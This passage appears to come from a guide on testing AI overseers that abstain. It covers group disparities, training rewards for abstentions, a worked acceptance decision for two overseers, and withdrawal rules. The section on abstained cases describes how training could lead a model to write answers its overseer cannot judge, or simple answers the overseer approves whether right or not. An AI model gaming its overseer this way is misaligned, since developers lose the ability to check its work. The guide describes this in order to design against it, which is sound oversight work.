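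Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups of cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, then raised the confidence required to answer and measured accuracy for each group. Average accuracy rose on all five. On pairs of sentences, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

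The cause is usually a shortcut that works for most cases. One of the models looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then confidently answers "no fluid" for patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has treated yet. Raising the confidence threshold removes doubtful answers about other patients but keeps these errors.

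An overseer of code might similarly learn to treat programs that pass their tests as correct. It would then be most confident that a faulty program is correct when the tests don't cover the fault.

Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Raising the threshold then helped all the groups. This training requires knowing each training case's group, so it can't correct for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

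Coverage can be as uneven as accuracy. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 program changes a week, of which 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 affect security. It gives verdicts on 8,400 of the ordinary changes and 100 of the security changes, and abstains on the rest. Its overall coverage is 85%, but it covers 93% of the ordinary changes and only 10% of the security changes.

### What abstained cases do in training

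If verdicts serve as training rewards, the developer also has to decide what reward, if any, to give when the overseer abstains. The simplest choice is to drop the case. This does little harm when the overseer abstains because two answers are equally good, since the model had nothing to learn from the comparison. But if abstentions are concentrated in one type of case, dropping them changes the mix of cases the model trains on. In the example above, security changes would fall from 10% of the training cases to 1.2% (100 of 8,500).

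Another choice is a neutral reward for abstention, such as 0 when approval earns +1 and rejection earns −1. On a question where a clear answer has a 90% chance of approval, the clear answer earns 0.8 on average, so the model does best by being clear. On a hard question where the chance is 30%, a clear answer earns −0.4 on average, while an answer so convoluted that the overseer abstains earns 0. Training would therefore favour answers the overseer can't judge on the hardest questions.

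Dropping the cases doesn't reliably prevent this. When training makes rejected answers less likely, other answers become more likely, and these can include ones the overseer can't judge. Penalising abstentions as heavily as rejections removes the reward for obscurity, but it also punishes correct answers that are too difficult for the overseer to judge. The model may then learn to give simple answers that the overseer confidently approves, whether or not they are right.

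A better method is to have experts judge a random sample of the abstained cases and give those verdicts more weight. If experts judge one in ten, each of their verdicts counts ten times, which on average restores the original mix of cases. This makes training noisier, because a single mistaken expert verdict also counts ten times. The developer should also track the abstention rate during training. If it rises while the questions stay the same, the model may be learning to write answers that the overseer can't judge.

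### A full decision

Suppose the developer in the example is considering two candidate overseers, wants at most 5% of verdicts to be wrong, and has experts who can review 1,500 changes a week.

Overseer C meets the error target at 60% coverage. It escalates 4,000 changes a week, but the experts can review only 1,500 of them. The developer could block the other 2,500, which would stop a quarter of the work, or accept C's doubtful verdicts on them, for which the error target no longer holds. C fails because it escalates more changes than the experts can review, even though its accepted verdicts are good enough.

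Overseer D covers 85% with a selective error of 4%. It escalates exactly 1,500 changes, and the experts are wrong on 20% of them, since these are the hard ones:

errors among accepted verdicts = 8,500 × 4% = 340

errors among expert verdicts = 1,500 × 20% = 300

total = 640 of 10,000, or 6.4%

D's accepted verdicts meet the 5% target, but the whole system does not. To bring the total down to 500 errors, the developer would have to cut D's selective error to about 2.4% or the experts' error rate to about 10.7%.

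D also leaves the experts no slack, so their queue will keep growing. Keeping their load at 90% allows only 1,350 escalations a week.

Splitting the errors by kind shows where the problem is. Suppose they fall as follows:

| | Ordinary changes | Security changes |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted verdicts | 8,400 | 100 |
| Wrong accepted verdicts | 310 | 30 |
| Expert verdicts | 600 | 900 |
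| Wrong expert verdicts | 60 | 240 |
| Error rate for the whole system | 4.1% | 27% |

The developer can approve D for ordinary changes, where it meets the target and uses less than half of the experts' time. It should not approve D for security changes. Sending all 1,000 security changes to the experts would raise their load to 1,600 changes and wouldn't help much, because the experts were wrong on more than a quarter of the security changes they reviewed. Until someone can check such changes reliably, the AI system should not make them.

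### What published rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, sets no error target, coverage floor or review capacity for human oversight. The FDA's requirements for retinal software like IDx-DR are closer to what an overseer needs. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the maker has to test the product under the expected conditions of use and report its accuracy for each possible output, with confidence intervals. It also has to measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, and write a protocol that defines what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, the maker has to file a new submission with the FDA before selling a version with that level of change.

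These requirements are for a product with a narrow task and a good reference diagnosis. They don't cover the capacity or errors of the eye specialists who receive the referrals. A developer who uses the requirements for an overseer also has to cover the capacity and errors of whoever receives its referrals.

### A written acceptance rule

The developer should write down the rule for passing before the test starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The table shows an example of such a rule applied to Overseer D.

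| Requirement | All changes | Ordinary changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Selective error of at most 5% | 4.0%: pass | 3.7%: pass |
| Coverage high enough to keep experts' load at 90% or less | 85%, needs 86.5%: fail | 93%, needs 85%: pass |
| Selective error of at most 10% for every kind of change | 30% on security: fail | Pass, if no smaller group exceeds 10% |
| At most 1,350 escalations a week | 1,500: fail | 600: pass |
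| Error of at most 5% for the whole system, including experts | 6.4%: fail | 4.1%: pass |

The first requirement also needs a level of assurance, such as 90%. With the binomial bound described earlier, 36 errors in 900 labelled verdicts would pass, but 16 in 400 would not, although both error rates are 4%. For ordinary changes, 22 errors in 600 would pass.

The developer also has to limit how many times an overseer can take the test. An overseer that is slightly too inaccurate has up to a 10% chance of passing a test with 90% assurance. If it can take five independent tests and needs to pass only one, the chance rises to as much as 41%. The developer should therefore retest a failed overseer only after a real change, and should report the earlier failures.

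The third requirement depends on someone choosing the kinds of change in advance. For code, changes might be grouped by programming language, size and whether they affect security. If a kind has too few labelled cases to support a conclusion, the result should be "not shown" instead of a pass. The developer can then escalate all cases of that kind, if the experts have time.

The rule can also require human overseers to give reasons for abstaining. In the firearms laboratory described in *Blind testing in firearms*, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has to record why, and a second examiner checks the decision. This takes time, so a developer might require it only for a random sample of abstentions.

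Finally, the rule should list the grounds for withdrawing approval:

- audits of accepted verdicts raise an alarm, or find serious errors among the most confident ones;
- escalations exceed 1,350 a week for two weeks in a row;
- the experts' error rate rises enough to push the whole system above 5%;
- the overseer, the AI system or the type of work changes, and nobody has repeated the test;
- security changes start to reach the overseer despite the restriction.

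The rule should name the person who can withdraw approval and specify what will replace the overseer the same day. Overseer D handles 8,400 ordinary changes a week that the experts have no time to review, so without a fallback the developer would be under pressure to keep using it after it had failed.
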